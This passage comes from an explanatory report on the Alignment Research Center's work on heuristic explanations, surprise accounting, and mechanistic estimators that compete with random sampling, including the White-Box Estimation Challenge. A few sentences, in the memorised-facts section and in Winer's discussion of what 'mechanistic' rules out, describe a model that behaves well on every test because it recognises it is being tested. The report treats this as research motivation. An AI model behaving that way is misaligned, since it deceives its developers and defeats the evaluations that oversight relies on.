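where the average is over a chosen distribution of expressions Y. This means that adding a multiple of X to the estimate would not reduce its average squared error. For instance, let Y be 2c₁ + 3c₂, where c₁ and c₂ are independent random numbers with mean 0 and variance 1. The estimate 3c₂ has the right average, but its error is 2c₁, so it isn't accurate with respect to c₁. Adding 2c₁ corrects it.

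This version ran into difficulties on two test problems. One was to estimate the average product of many normally distributed quantities. The exact answer is a sum over every way of dividing the quantities into pairs, and 20 quantities can be paired in about 655 million ways. Two arguments might each calculate a different part of this sum. To combine them accurately with fixed weights, the estimator has to calculate how much the parts overlap. Christiano and his co-authors proved that this is at least as hard as counting all the solutions to a general logic puzzle, which computer scientists consider infeasible for large puzzles. They found a way to combine the arguments approximately, but it can be very slow when the arguments overlap heavily.

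The other problem was the permanent, a sum of products of matrix entries that is similarly hard to calculate. A standard regression could combine three simple estimates accurately, but the result was sometimes negative for matrices with no negative entries, whose permanents can't be negative. A more natural way to combine the estimates avoided this but wasn't accurate in the required sense. The choice of distribution is also arbitrary, and a different one can change which estimates count as accurate.

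The paper concludes that accuracy isn't an adequate substitute for the first two properties and offers no other. As of that paper, heuristic explanation had a clear aim and many convincing informal examples, but no general estimator that could fill the role of a proof verifier.

### An estimate for the Max-of-K network

A researcher can still write a heuristic argument for one particular kind of network. Gabriel Wu did this for Max-of-K while visiting ARC, in *max of k Heuristic Estimator* (2024). (Wu wasn't part of the team that studied group operations.) Wu's network has the same design as those in the compact proofs, but its lists contain ten distinct numbers.

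Wu estimated soft accuracy, the average probability that the network assigns to the right answer. A network that always assigns 60% probability to the right answer has 100% ordinary accuracy but 60% soft accuracy.

The argument roughly follows the cubic proof. It multiplies out the same tables for attention, copying and the direct path, and considers each possible maximum separately. Wu then estimates how the remaining variation is distributed, whereas the proof uses the worst case. Wu represents each uncertain quantity by ten values, which are the averages of its lowest tenth, its next tenth and so on. To add two quantities, Wu assumes they are independent, adds all 100 pairs of values, sorts the sums and averages them in groups of ten.

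For each maximum, the calculation has three steps:

1. It works out how the attention scores of the maximum and of a random smaller number are distributed. To find the share of attention that the maximum gets, it presumes that the scores of the nine smaller numbers are independent.
2. It estimates each logit by adding the contributions from the maximum, the smaller numbers, the direct path and the positions, as though they were independent of one another.
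3. It applies the softmax function to get the average probability of the right answer.

Some of these presumptions are false. The numbers in a list are all different, so each number limits what the others can be. The calculation also treats the attention a smaller number gets as independent of what the head copies from it, although both depend on which number it is. A proof would have to bound the effect of these dependencies, but Wu's estimate leaves them out.

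The estimate took about three seconds and gave a soft accuracy of 99.992%, compared with a true figure of 99.990%. The table lists this estimate alongside the cubic proof's bounds, which are averages over many networks.

| Method | List length | Quantity | True value | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cubic proof | 4 | Accuracy on all lists | 99.92% | At least 95.3% |
| Cubic proof | 10 | Accuracy on all lists | 99.9% | At least 91.4% |
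| Heuristic estimate | 10 | Soft accuracy on lists without repeats | 99.990% | About 99.992% |

ARC concludes that the heuristic estimate is much closer to the truth than the proved bounds are. That is correct, but the comparison isn't exact, because the networks, the inputs and the measure of performance all differ. The trained network is also an easy test, because guessing 100% would have been wrong by only 0.01 percentage points.

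In a second, more informative experiment, Wu added random noise to every weight of the trained network to produce 100 versions with varying soft accuracy, then compared each version's estimated soft accuracy with its soft accuracy on 10,000 sampled lists. The estimates followed the true values but were about 2.5 percentage points too high on average. They consistently fell when Wu used more than ten values to represent each quantity, so the coarse representation may explain part of the error. Wu was "somewhat satisfied" with the results and considered cherry-picking unlikely, because the method has few adjustable settings and the results didn't influence its design.

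The estimates' average error of 2.5 points is smaller than the cubic proof's gap of about 8.5 points for lists of ten, but it is more dangerous because the estimates usually overstated the network's accuracy, which a valid lower bound never does. The estimates also came with no limit on how large the error could be, so Wu had to measure it by sampling.

Wu also wrote this argument by hand for a single architecture. A later thesis, *Deduction-Projection Estimators for Understanding Neural Networks* (Wu, 2025), develops a more general family of methods that estimate a network's properties by tracking how it processes activations over a whole distribution of inputs.

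## Measuring an explanation by the surprise it removes

A compact proof is judged by its length and the tightness of its bound, but a heuristic explanation proves no bound, so it needs a different measure. In June 2024, Jacob Hilton of ARC described one called surprise accounting, which measures how surprising a network's behaviour remains to someone who has the explanation.

Surprise has its meaning from information theory here. An event with probability p carries log₂(1/p) bits of surprise, so a coin landing heads carries 1 bit and a one-in-1,024 event carries 10. The surprises of independent events add up. The formula that ARC uses is

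total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise of the behaviour given the explanation

The first term counts how often the explanation relies on something that happens to be true of the network. The second measures how unlikely the behaviour would be given only the explanation, and a lower total is better.

### A circuit that always outputs TRUE

ARC's worked example is a circuit of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE when both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate outputs TRUE when at least one input is, and a NOT gate reverses its single input. The circuit has two halves of the same shape. Each half takes the same eight inputs and combines them in pairs through three layers of AND or OR gates, with four gates in the first layer, two in the second and one in the third. A final gate combines the outputs of the two halves. NOT gates sit on some of the connections, and the arrangement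 looks random. The eight inputs have 2⁸ = 256 possible settings, and the circuit outputs TRUE for all of them.

Without an explanation, each output could just as easily have been FALSE. That is 1 bit of surprise for each setting:

0 + 256 × log₂(2) = 256 bits

The simplest explanation is that the final gate is an OR. Noticing this costs 1 bit, because the gate could have been an AND. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of its four possible pairs of inputs, so the expected chance of TRUE rises to 75%:

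1 + 256 × log₂(1/0.75) ≈ 107.25 bits

The NOT gates also follow a pattern. Each gate input in the top half has a counterpart in the bottom half. In the first layer, exactly one of the two always has a NOT. In later layers, either both have one or neither does. The first-layer gates in the two halves therefore receive exactly opposite inputs, a correlation of −1. If two matching gates are of different types, their outputs are also opposite. If they are of the same type, the connection disappears on average. The types are still unknown at this stage, so the correlation halves with each layer, to −0.5, −0.25 and finally −0.125 at the last gate. This slightly reduces the chance that both halves output FALSE, and the chance of TRUE rises to 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.125 = 78.125%. The pattern covers 15 pairs of gate inputs and costs 1 bit for each:

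16 + 256 × log₂(1/0.78125) ≈ 107.17 bits

The 15 extra bits buy a reduction of only 15.08 bits, so this explanation is barely better than the previous one. But wherever the top half has an AND, the bottom half has an OR, and vice versa. Noticing this for all seven pairs of gates costs 7 more bits. The bottom half then always outputs the opposite of the top half, so one of them is always TRUE and nothing surprising remains:

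23 + 0 = 23 bits

| Facts in the explanation | Surprise of the explanation | Expected chance of TRUE | Surprise left | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 50% | 256 | 256 |
| Final gate is an OR | 1 | 75% | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Pattern of NOT gates as well | 16 | 78.1% | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Matching gates are of opposite types as well | 23 | 100% | 0 | 23 |

The last explanation is also a proof that the circuit always outputs TRUE, but the two before it are not. A prover who knows only that the final gate is an OR can't guarantee TRUE for even one setting of the inputs, because both halves might output FALSE. The best explanation needn't be a proof. If the circuit computed a cryptographic hash function, ARC would expect no explanation to do better than treating its output as random.

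### Knowing when to stop looking

ARC built the circuit by choosing the top half at random, negating it to get the bottom half, and joining the two with an OR. It concludes that no structure remains to exploit, unless the construction was accidentally redundant. More generally, ARC suggests comparing the total surprise with the amount of optimisation that produced the behaviour. If they match, we have no reason to expect a better explanation.

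The construction is redundant. Consider a smaller circuit with one gate in each half. The top gate receives x₁ and x₂, the bottom gate receives their opposites, and an OR combines the results. The output is always TRUE if the top gate is an AND and the bottom one an OR, but also if both are ORs. It can be FALSE only if both are ANDs. The explanation therefore needs to specify only that the gates aren't both ANDs, which is true of three of the four combinations and takes log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.42 bits instead of 1.

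The same reasoning works for all seven pairs in ARC's circuit, except that the forbidden combination is two ORs when an odd number of NOTs lies between the gates and the output. These pairs now account for 2.9 bits instead of 7, which lowers the total from 23 to about 18.9, and the result is still a proof. ARC had made the two halves exact opposites, which is more than the behaviour requires, so an explanation that matches the optimisation isn't always the best one.

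### Comparison with length and tightness

ARC describes the two kinds of surprise as analogous to proof length and tightness. The analogy is close in some respects but not in others:

| | Compact proof | Surprise accounting |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the explanation | Operations needed to check it | Bits for facts that happen to hold |
| What remains unexplained | Gap between the bound and the true accuracy | Bits of surprise left in the behaviour |
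| No explanation of the circuit | No work, guarantees 0% TRUE | 0 + 256 bits |
| Checking every setting of the circuit | 256 runs, guarantees 100% TRUE | 256 + 0 bits |
| Treatment of unknown parts | Worst case | Presumed unrelated |
| Target | About one step per weight and per input | Bits of optimisation behind the behaviour |

The main advantage of surprise accounting is that it measures explanations in a common unit, bits, so any two can always be ranked by their totals. The theory of compact proofs has no such ranking when one proof is shorter than another but looser, because it doesn't determine how much accuracy to give up for a shorter proof.

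Because this measure is a single number, a computer can also minimise it. ARC proposes setting up a general explanation with adjustable parameters and tuning them by gradient descent, the same method that trains the network. In the circuit, the parameters would include whether each pair of gate inputs matches or differs. ARC expects that this tuning would have to happen alongside the network's training, to account for how training shaped the network and for any backdoors.

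The two measures also treat computation differently. Surprise accounting counts the surprise of results, not the computation needed to get them, so a long calculation adds nothing if its result follows from what the explanation has already established. The instruction "run every setting" is short, but each of the 256 results that comes out TRUE adds one bit of surprise, so brute force scores no better than having no explanation. As with description length, however, an explanation could score well and still take far too long to use.

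### The Bayesian information criterion

ARC compares total surprise to the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), a standard score for choosing between statistical models. For a model with k adjustable parameters, n data points and a highest achievable probability L of producing the data, it is

BIC = k ln n − 2 ln L

Dividing by 2 ln 2 converts this to bits:

(k/2) × log₂ n + log₂(1/L)

The first term penalizes the model's complexity, and the second is the surprise of the data given the model. An extra parameter is worthwhile only if it reduces the second term by more than it adds to the first. The NOT gates met the same test in surprise accounting, but they removed only slightly more surprise than they added.

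The two scores measure different things, though. The BIC would allow someone to model the circuit's 256 outputs as flips of a coin with an unknown bias. The model's one parameter adds ½ × log₂ 256 = 4 bits, and a coin that always lands on TRUE fits the data perfectly, so the total is 4 bits, far below 23. But this model describes only the outputs, whereas surprise accounting requires an explanation of why this particular circuit's gates produce them. Under surprise accounting, merely asserting that the output is always TRUE would leave the full 256 bits.

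### Memorised facts

A lookup table, which lists each input with its output, is a hard case for any measure of explanations. A network that has memorised unrelated facts may contain nothing to find beyond such a table, even though the table seems to explain nothing.

Suppose a network gives the past tense of 1,000 English verbs, and each correct answer carries 10 bits of surprise. A table of all the answers takes 10,000 bits and leaves no surprise, so the total of description length and remaining surprise is the same as with no explanation. Now suppose someone finds that the network adds "-ed" to 900 of the verbs, and describing this mechanism takes 100 bits. Marking which 100 verbs are exceptions takes about 470 bits, and listing their past tenses takes 1,000. The total falls to about 1,570 bits.

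The exceptions are still in a lookup table, which ARC considers good enough unless an explanation that uses how the network generalises has a lower total. A proof that the network gets the exceptions right would probably also have to check them one by one. The proof's length would not show whether these checks were unavoidable or we had failed to understand the network. Surprise accounting can distinguish the two cases in principle, because if training had to put about 1,000 bits into the weights to store the exceptions, a 1,000-bit table leaves nothing to explain.

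The more worrying case is a table recording that a network behaved well on every test, when it may have done so only because it recognised the tests. An explanation describing this mechanism should have a lower total than the table, but someone has to find it. In *Returning to ARC* (2026), Paul Christiano, now ARC's executive director, bets that explaining a behaviour is not much harder than finding it was, though he gives this less than even odds.

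Real data adds a further complication because it reflects facts about the world that nobody could deduce from a network's arithmetic, such as the English past tense of "go" being "went". According to Christiano, one of ARC's most ambitious goals is to separate what a network learns about its environment from how its computation works.

### How to count the bits

The single bit for the final OR gate depends on assuming that the gate was equally likely to be an AND or an OR. If all sixteen possible two-input gates were equally likely, noticing the OR would take 4 bits. If nine in ten gates in such circuits were ORs, it would take only 0.15 bits. ARC's researchers call the assumed range of alternatives a reference class. When readers of the post questioned the choice, the reply was that it is somewhat arbitrary and that the problem remained unsolved.

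If an explanation's length is measured as the length of a computer program that produces it, a standard theorem shows that changing the programming language changes this length by at most a fixed amount, the length of a translator between the two languages. A translator could easily be longer than a 23-bit explanation, so the theorem doesn't help with the circuit. The translator's length might matter little for a network with billions of weights, but ARC's examples count surprising facts instead of program length, and the theorem doesn't cover that.

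Choosing the number of cases is a separate problem, because it can change which explanation has the lowest total. The circuit has exactly 256 cases, but a language model has no natural number of them. If someone had tested the circuit on only 20 settings, the OR gate alone would have a total of 9.3 bits and do better than the full 23-bit explanation. The full explanation has the lower total only with 54 or more settings.

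Readers also asked how to apply the method when nobody knows what a network does on every input. The suggested answer was to sample inputs, find the best explanation of the network's behaviour on them, and see what it implies for the rest. In the circuit, this works well after 100 tests that all give TRUE. The 23-bit explanation is then clearly better than the OR gate alone, at 42.5 bits, and it proves that the other 156 settings also give TRUE. After only 20 tests, the preferred explanation would still leave a 25% chance of FALSE on each new setting.

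### Totals for trained networks

The Alignment Research Center has computed a total for at least one trained network, the smallest of the three analysed in *AlgZoo*. This network has 10 weights and two hidden units. It reads two numbers, x₀ and then x₁, and outputs the position of the smaller one. It is wrong on about one input in 13,000. The difference between the scores it gives the two answers is always a₀x₀ − a₁x₁, where both coefficients are positive but vary between six regions of the input space. The network is right if a₀ and a₁ are nearly equal in two of the regions and the correct coefficient is larger in each of the other four.

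| Observation | Bits |
|---|---|
| Signs of the 10 weights | 10 |
| Whether each of the four weights between hidden units is above or below 1 in size | 4 |
| Which coefficient is larger in four regions | 4 |
| Coefficients equal to within one part in 2,048 in two regions | 22 |
| Surprise left in the accuracy | About 0 |
| Total | About 40 |

The researchers define full understanding as a total no higher than the number of bits of optimisation used to select the network. They think 40 bits plausibly meets this standard, because training probably had to make the coefficients almost equal. But they didn't measure the optimisation independently, so the match is partly an assumption. The count is also slightly too high. Swapping the two hidden units gives an equivalent network with a different pattern of signs, and an explanation that accepted either pattern would save one bit.

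Checking every region separately wouldn't count as full understanding for a much deeper network. The number of regions grows exponentially with depth, so the explanation would soon take more bits than the weights, whose size is an upper limit on the optimisation. For a network with 32 weights, the researchers used approximate symmetries to reduce the number of checks. They think they more or less fully understand this network, but are less sure. For one with 432 weights, they could describe some of the hidden units but couldn't use those descriptions to estimate its accuracy adequately.

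By early 2026, ARC was focusing less on full understanding and more on how accurate an estimate is for a given amount of computation. It appears not to have published a total surprise figure for a Max-of-K network, and no one seems to have published scores on both measures for any trained network.

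## Estimates that must compete with random sampling

Since 2025, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) has tested heuristic methods by comparing them with random sampling. Given the same amount of computation, a method's estimate should be at least as accurate as sampling's. Before then, according to ARC's *Competing with sampling*, ARC had no particular benchmark for deciding whether its estimates were good enough.

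Random sampling is hard to beat on ordinary questions. Its expected squared error is the variance of the network's output divided by the number of inputs sampled. This holds however large or complicated the network is.

Sampling is much worse at estimating the probability of rare events, which matter most to ARC. Suppose an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in a million. If the conditions are independent, a catastrophe has a probability of one in 10¹⁸, and it would take about 10¹⁸ random inputs to see one. Someone who knows about the three conditions can estimate each probability from about a million inputs and multiply the results. But this works only if the conditions are independent. If the same inputs trigger all three, a catastrophe happens once in a million inputs, a trillion times as often as estimated.

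### The matching sampling principle

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) conjectures that a mechanistic estimate can always do at least as well as sampling, and calls this the matching sampling principle. Mike Winer of ARC gives the average-case form in *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (June 2026): for any architecture and any precision, some mechanistic estimator at least matches sampling on average over random instances of that architecture. A random instance of a neural network has random weights, as it would before training.

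Trained weights are not random, so the full principle also gives the estimator advice about their structure. Let M_θ(c, x) be the output of a network with weights θ, where x is a random input and c is a random "context" that determines which question is being asked about the network. The advice is π, and the tolerance ε sets the computing budget at 1/ε² runs of the network. A tolerance of 0.01, for example, allows 10,000 runs. The principle states that every architecture has an estimator G, and every choice of weights has some advice π, for which

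E_c[(G(θ, π, c, ε) − E_x[M_θ(c, x)])²] ≤ ε² × E_c[Var_x(M_θ(c, x))]

The left side is the estimator's average squared error, and the right side is the error of sampling with 1/ε² inputs. G must be mechanistic, and its running time can be at most a constant multiple of the time that sampling would take. The length of the advice can be at most a constant multiple of the length of the weights.

The context c is there to prevent cheating. With only one quantity to estimate, the advice could contain the answer. If c consists of 50 random bits, there are about 10¹⁵ possible questions, too many for the advice to contain all the answers.

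This form of the principle requires only that good advice exists. A more practical version adds that for every training algorithm, there is an explaining algorithm that can produce the advice in about the same time as training. Training and explaining a model would then take roughly twice as much computation as training alone, which ARC considers a small sacrifice to avoid a catastrophe.

### Why ARC expects it to hold

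*Competing with sampling* illustrates the reasoning with a logic circuit that has 100 input bits. A simple heuristic argument gives an estimate that the circuit outputs 1 on 50% of inputs, but the true share is 49%. About 10,000 random inputs would be enough to detect the difference. A mechanistic estimator has to find a reason for the difference, and ARC argues that a difference too large to be chance must have one.

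The reason might be that several gates use the same inputs, which makes their outputs related. If the advice includes this fact, the estimator can correct its calculation without running the circuit. Alternatively, the output might depend on only the first 10 bits and happen to be 1 for 49% of their 1,024 possible settings. The 49% has no further explanation, but if the advice lists those 10 bits, the estimator can check all 1,024 settings.

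With time for only 512 runs, the estimator would check 512 settings and assume that the others are split evenly. Its typical error would be about 1.1 percentage points, compared with 2.2 for random sampling. This is why, under the principle, estimators are only expected to match sampling in general. If the behaviour contains unexplainable randomness, a mechanistic estimator may do only slightly better than sampling. ARC hopes that an estimator that never does worse than sampling will do far better on trained networks, because they have a lot of structure to exploit.

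The argument has a gap, since structure can exist without being usable. To be usable, the advice must be short, and the estimator must be able to use it to compute an estimate within the time limit. ARC has no proof that both are always possible.

### What "mechanistic" rules out

"Mechanistic" has no formal definition, but Winer's working rule is never to assume that unobserved behaviour resembles observed behaviour. The rule applies to every part of a network as well as to the whole, so if two neurons are correlated on 100 sampled inputs, a mechanistic estimator may not conclude from this that they are correlated in general.

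Winer's example is to estimate how many of the whole numbers up to 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) have an even number of prime factors, counting repeated factors separately. For instance, 12 = 2 × 2 × 3 has three, so it counts as odd. Let λ(i) be +1 if i has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. The quantity to estimate is the average

S = (λ(1) + λ(2) + … + λ(2³⁰)) / 2³⁰

Suppose someone checks 10,000 randomly chosen numbers and finds 5,100 even and 4,900 odd. The sampling estimate of S is the difference of 200 divided by 10,000, or 0.02. A mechanistic estimator starts from the presumption that each value is equally likely to be +1 or −1 and is independent of the others. Under that presumption, the checked numbers provide no information about the unchecked ones, so the estimate is 200 divided by 2³⁰, or about 0.0000002.

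If the values behave like independent coin flips, S is typically about 1/√(2³⁰), or 0.00003, so the mechanistic estimate is off by about that much even with no checks. Sampling has a typical error of 0.01 after 10,000 checks and would need about a billion checks to do as well. The estimate is still mechanistic if the numbers to check are chosen at random, as long as the estimator doesn't extend the result to the unchecked numbers.

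The estimate would be very bad if its presumptions were wrong. Winer notes that mathematicians had proved that even and odd counts are equally common in the long run, and writes that the independence of different values would follow from the Riemann hypothesis. That hypothesis was unproved when Winer wrote, but a proof made with AI followed in November 2026. The proof supports the estimate of zero because it implies that the sum of the values stays about as small as a sum of coin flips would. But it establishes less than Winer suggests, because it doesn't imply Chowla's conjecture, a separate statement that the values for neighbouring numbers are unrelated. ARC claims that if a presumption of this kind fails, some argument explains the failure, and the estimator can take that argument as advice. It doesn't claim that every such presumption is true or provable.

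Winer also connects the rule to deception. A model might behave well on every tested input because it detects that it is being tested, so its developers shouldn't extrapolate from those inputs. Examining one neuron at a time wouldn't help, because the deception would lie in how neurons work together. Winer therefore wants to break a model into pieces that are simple and unable to "conspire" with one another.

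### Following a distribution through the layers

The principle has had its clearest success so far with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) that have random weights. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) estimates the average output of these networks without running them on any input. Wilson Wu, a joint first author, had earlier led the study of compact proofs for group operations.

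The method, cumulant propagation, approximately describes the activations at each layer using the description of the layer before. Each description consists of cumulants, which measure averages, covariances and dependence among larger groups of activations. Inputs come from a standard normal distribution (the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1), so at the start every variance is 1 and every other cumulant is 0.

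A small network shows the idea. It has two independent inputs and two hidden layers:

h₁ = max(0, 0.6x₁ + 0.8x₂)

h₂ = max(0, 0.8x₁ − 0.6x₂)

output = max(0, h₁ − h₂)

The two weighted sums in the first layer are independent, each with mean 0 and variance 1. After ReLU, each has mean 0.399 and variance 0.341. The difference h₁ − h₂ therefore has mean 0 and variance 0.682. If it followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.399 × √0.682 ≈ 0.329.

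The true average is 0.282. The estimate is too high because h₁ − h₂ doesn't follow a bell curve. For example, it is exactly zero on a quarter of inputs, when both units are inactive. The fourth-order cumulant measures part of this departure, and a standard correction based on it lowers the estimate to 0.313.

| Method | Estimate | Random inputs needed for a similar error |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and variance only | 0.329 | about 117 |
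| Fourth-order cumulant as well | 0.313 | about 275 |
| Exact answer | 0.282 | |

The approximation improves in wide networks because each unit adds up many weakly related terms, and such sums tend to follow a bell curve. The cumulants beyond the covariances are then small corrections, but their number grows quickly with order. A layer with 256 neurons has 256 means, 65,536 entries in its covariance matrix, about 16.8 million third-order entries and 4.3 billion fourth-order ones, many of them duplicates. The user therefore chooses a maximum order, K, and the method drops almost everything above it.

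At each matrix multiplication, the method updates the cumulants exactly, apart from errors carried over from earlier layers. ReLU is harder because it mixes cumulants of all orders. The method approximates ReLU with a series of polynomials, called a Hermite expansion, and keeps only the largest terms.

The basic method needed two adjustments. In a wide network, two different neurons are only weakly related, so dropping the later terms for that pair does little harm. But a neuron is perfectly correlated with itself, so dropping those terms from its variance leaves an error that does not shrink as the network gets wider. Wu and colleagues therefore handle cumulants that involve the same neuron more than once separately. When K is odd, they also keep one number that summarises part of the next order. As their theory had predicted, increasing the width did not reduce the error without these two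 changes.

### Faster than sampling, if the network is wide

For networks with n neurons per layer and a fixed number of layers, Wu and colleagues proved these rates:

| Method | Mean squared error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | ε² | n²/ε² |
| Basic cumulant propagation | ε² | n²/ε² |
| Factorised version | ε² | n/ε² |

The rates leave out constant factors, and the errors are averages over the random weights. The factorised version stores the largest tables of cumulants in compressed form. It is faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the width, but only when the required squared error is about 1/n² or smaller. The proofs assume polynomial activation functions, so the evidence for ReLU comes from experiments.

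Wu and colleagues tested ReLU networks with up to 256 neurons per layer and 2 to 12 hidden layers. To find the true averages, they ran about 17 billion random inputs. At a width of 256, they compared the error of their factorised methods with that of sampling for the same number of floating-point operations:

| Hidden layers | Result against sampling |
|---|---|
| 2 | About 1,000 times better |
| 4 | About 10 to 100 times better |
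| 8 | Worse once K reaches 4 |

Quasi-Monte Carlo sampling, which spreads its inputs more evenly than random draws, was 1 to 10 times better than ordinary sampling. The size of the mechanistic method's advantage therefore depends on which kind of sampling it is compared with, but at 2 and 4 layers it generally improved on ordinary sampling by more than quasi-Monte Carlo did.

The algorithms' main weakness is depth. Wu and colleagues conjecture that the squared error is at most (L/n)^K times a constant that depends on K, where L is the number of hidden layers. A higher order therefore helps only if the network is wide enough for its depth. They don't know whether a mechanistic method can match sampling for very deep random MLPs, or for narrow ones when the required error is extremely small, so the average-case principle is unproved even for this simple architecture. The Alignment Research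 Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take more wall-clock time than sampling, because the researchers didn't try to optimize them for hardware.

The results for rare events are closer to ARC's eventual purpose. Wu and colleagues replaced the last ReLU with a function that outputs 1 when its input exceeds 3 and 0 otherwise, so its average output is the probability that its input exceeds 3. They used networks with four hidden layers and gave their method about as much computation as running 5,695 random inputs. With that many inputs, sampling does worse than guessing zero once the probability falls below about one in 5,695. The mechanistic estimate had a relative error of under 30% for probabilities around one in 570,000, and it still outperformed all the alternatives they tried for probabilities down to nearly one in 57 million.

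They also used the estimates for training. Because the estimated loss changes smoothly with the weights, training can adjust the weights to reduce it without running the network on any examples. They used this method to train a network of width 8 to imitate a random network of width 16. It worked, but was slightly less efficient than ordinary training, possibly because the estimates are reliable only for random weights, and the imitating network's weights stop being random as it learns.

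If mechanistic training worked for useful networks, it could penalise a dangerous behaviour that never occurred in the training examples. So far the method has estimated rare events only in untrained networks.

### Other random problems and a failed shortcut

ARC has found competitive estimators for several random problems outside neural networks. In one problem, the goal is to estimate how often a random direction is within 90 degrees of every direction in a random list. Each condition holds half the time, so with three directions the default estimate is 1/8. If two of the directions are 60 degrees apart, the chance of satisfying both of their conditions is 1/3 rather than 1/4, so the estimate has to account for the angle between them. ARC's method adds the directions one at a time. After each one, it replaces the exact yes-or-no function with the closest polynomial of limited degree, whose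 average it can calculate.

*Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* (Hilton, Robinson and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to estimating the share of assignments that satisfy a random logical formula and the permanents of random matrices. Like the random MLPs, these problems have no trained part, so the estimator needs no advice.

ARC then hoped to replace the vague word "mechanistic" with something a computer could check. The squared error of sampling after n random inputs is proportional to 1/n. The running total of these errors grows without limit, but slowly, reaching only about 14 times the first error after a million inputs. An estimator whose squared errors add up to a finite total must therefore be slightly better than sampling in the long run. If every problem had such an estimator, researchers could ask AI systems to search for estimators with this formal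 property and hope that the results would be mechanistic.

ARC found estimators with finite totals for several problems, including random logical formulas. But in December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues announced in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample to the general conjecture, which they checked in Lean. Strictly, the counterexample disproves a version that counts only how often an algorithm reads its data, but they think the main conjecture is very likely false too. Another problem is that quasi-Monte Carlo sampling often satisfies the formal property without being mechanistic.

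The counterexample doesn't refute the matching sampling principle, which requires estimates only to do as well as random sampling. Hilton and colleagues describe it as weak evidence against the principle and stronger evidence against the hope of finding a simple formal substitute for it. ARC's researchers and visitors had spent about a person-year on the conjecture. They now call that a strategic mistake, partly because it was predictable that AI systems would soon become good at such problems.

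### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In June 2026, ARC and the competition platform AIcrowd opened its methods for random MLPs to outside competition. Hilton, Christiano and Wu (2026), in *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*, invited entrants to improve on ARC's own algorithms. An entry is a program that receives a network's weights and a fixed computing budget and estimates the average activation of every neuron. Only the last layer counts towards the main score, which AIcrowd calculates as

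score = mean squared error × max(0.5, share of the budget used)

A lower score is better. Using less than half the budget brings no further reward, so an inaccurate guess can't win by using very little of it. Any method is allowed, including sampling. AIcrowd planned to decide the prizes by running each team's chosen program on networks that nobody had seen.

| Round | Width | Hidden layers | Budget per network (operations) | Random inputs the budget allows |
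|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warm-up | 256 | 8 | 3.4 × 10¹⁰ | about 32,000 |
| Phase 1 | 256 | 32 | 2.7 × 10¹¹ | about 65,000 |
| Phase 2 | 1,024 | 16 | 2.2 × 10¹² | about 65,000 |

The Phase 1 networks were much deeper than any in ARC's published experiments, and cumulant methods performed poorly on them. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods tended to be variations of sampling. One entrant built an estimator from means, covariances and selected higher cumulants and found that it performed worse than sampling at this width and depth.

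The entry described in *Kerdock/MUB Spherical Cubature for White-Box Activation Estimation* (skye_nygaard, 2026) shows how much a better choice of inputs can achieve. These networks have no bias terms, so doubling an input doubles every activation, and only the input's direction needs careful sampling. The entry ran each network on a fixed set of directions, chosen so that the average of any polynomial of degree five or less over the set equals its average over all directions. (On a circle, the corners of a regular hexagon have this property.) It also multiplied matrices by a faster method.

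On 50 public networks, the method scored 4.2 times better than ordinary sampling. Part of this gain came from the reward for staying under the budget, and the squared error was about 2.7 times lower. The method isn't mechanistic by Winer's rule, because it still assumes that the network's average on the chosen inputs matches its average on the rest.

Published entries give only a partial picture of Phase 1. According to *A technique census of Phase 1*, one entrant looked through 1,405 graded submissions and found 864 that scored better than the entrant's own. Nearly all of those 864 had no public description. The score prizes gave teams a reason to keep their methods secret. A separate prize rewarded ideas, and the Alignment Research Center's *Algorithmic contribution prize guidelines* favour mechanistic methods over those that rely heavily on sampling.

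For Phase 2, the organisers made the networks wider and shallower to help cumulant methods, cutting the ratio of depth to width from 1/8 to 1/64. If the error bound that Wu and colleagues conjecture is right, this change lowers the bound by a factor of 8³ = 512 for a method that tracks third-order cumulants. The budget still allows about 65,000 random inputs. AIcrowd nonetheless expected 16 layers to be a challenge.

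Submissions closed on 17 October 2026, and entrants expected to learn the winners on 15 November. Neither AIcrowd nor ARC appears to have published final results for either phase by early December, so it isn't yet known whether a mechanistic method won. Phase 1 shows that the advantage over sampling in ARC's paper doesn't extend to much deeper networks of the same width. This doesn't rule out a mechanistic method that succeeds there, since the contest compared only the methods that entrants found in a few weeks.

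### Why trained networks are harder

Cumulant propagation works on wide random networks because the low-order cumulants contain most of the information. Training can create exceptions. Suppose training makes one unit equal to the product of ten other units, each of which is independently +1 or −1. Any ten of the eleven units are independent, so the connection appears only in a cumulant that includes all eleven. A method that stops at fourth order would miss it. The Alignment Research Center hopes that the estimator could use advice specifying which high-order connections to follow, and that this advice could be updated after each training step.

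ARC's first serious attempt to handle trained weights uses MLPs with one very wide hidden layer. The weights into that layer stay random, and only the weights out of it are trained. ARC approximates the network's output before the final activation function with a polynomial in the inputs. The average of the final output can then be calculated from the polynomial's average, variance and higher cumulants.

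This leaves two problems. First, calculating the polynomial's coefficients takes a lot of computation, so the estimator receives them as advice. When the hidden layer is wide enough compared with the computing budget, the advice can hold all the coefficients the estimator needs, and ARC believes that an explaining algorithm could learn them during training. Second, the estimator must combine the coefficients into cumulants by summing an infinite series. If the hidden layer is enormously wider than the input, the estimator has time to approximate the series by brute force. For more moderate widths, ARC was still looking for a fast enough method when it described the work in 2025. It also warned that even a successful algorithm might be so complicated that sampling would be faster in practice.

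Winer said in June 2026 that ARC didn't have "a single non-trivial problem of this type we fully understand", referring to problems in which an estimator must be given information about structure. Winer added that continued failure would be a huge red flag.

### AlgZoo

ARC has also approached the problem by starting with trained networks small enough to study in detail. Its *AlgZoo* collection contains networks with 8 to 1,408 parameters, all trained on simple algorithmic tasks. The three that ARC analysed most closely read a list of numbers one at a time and are trained to output the position of the second-largest.

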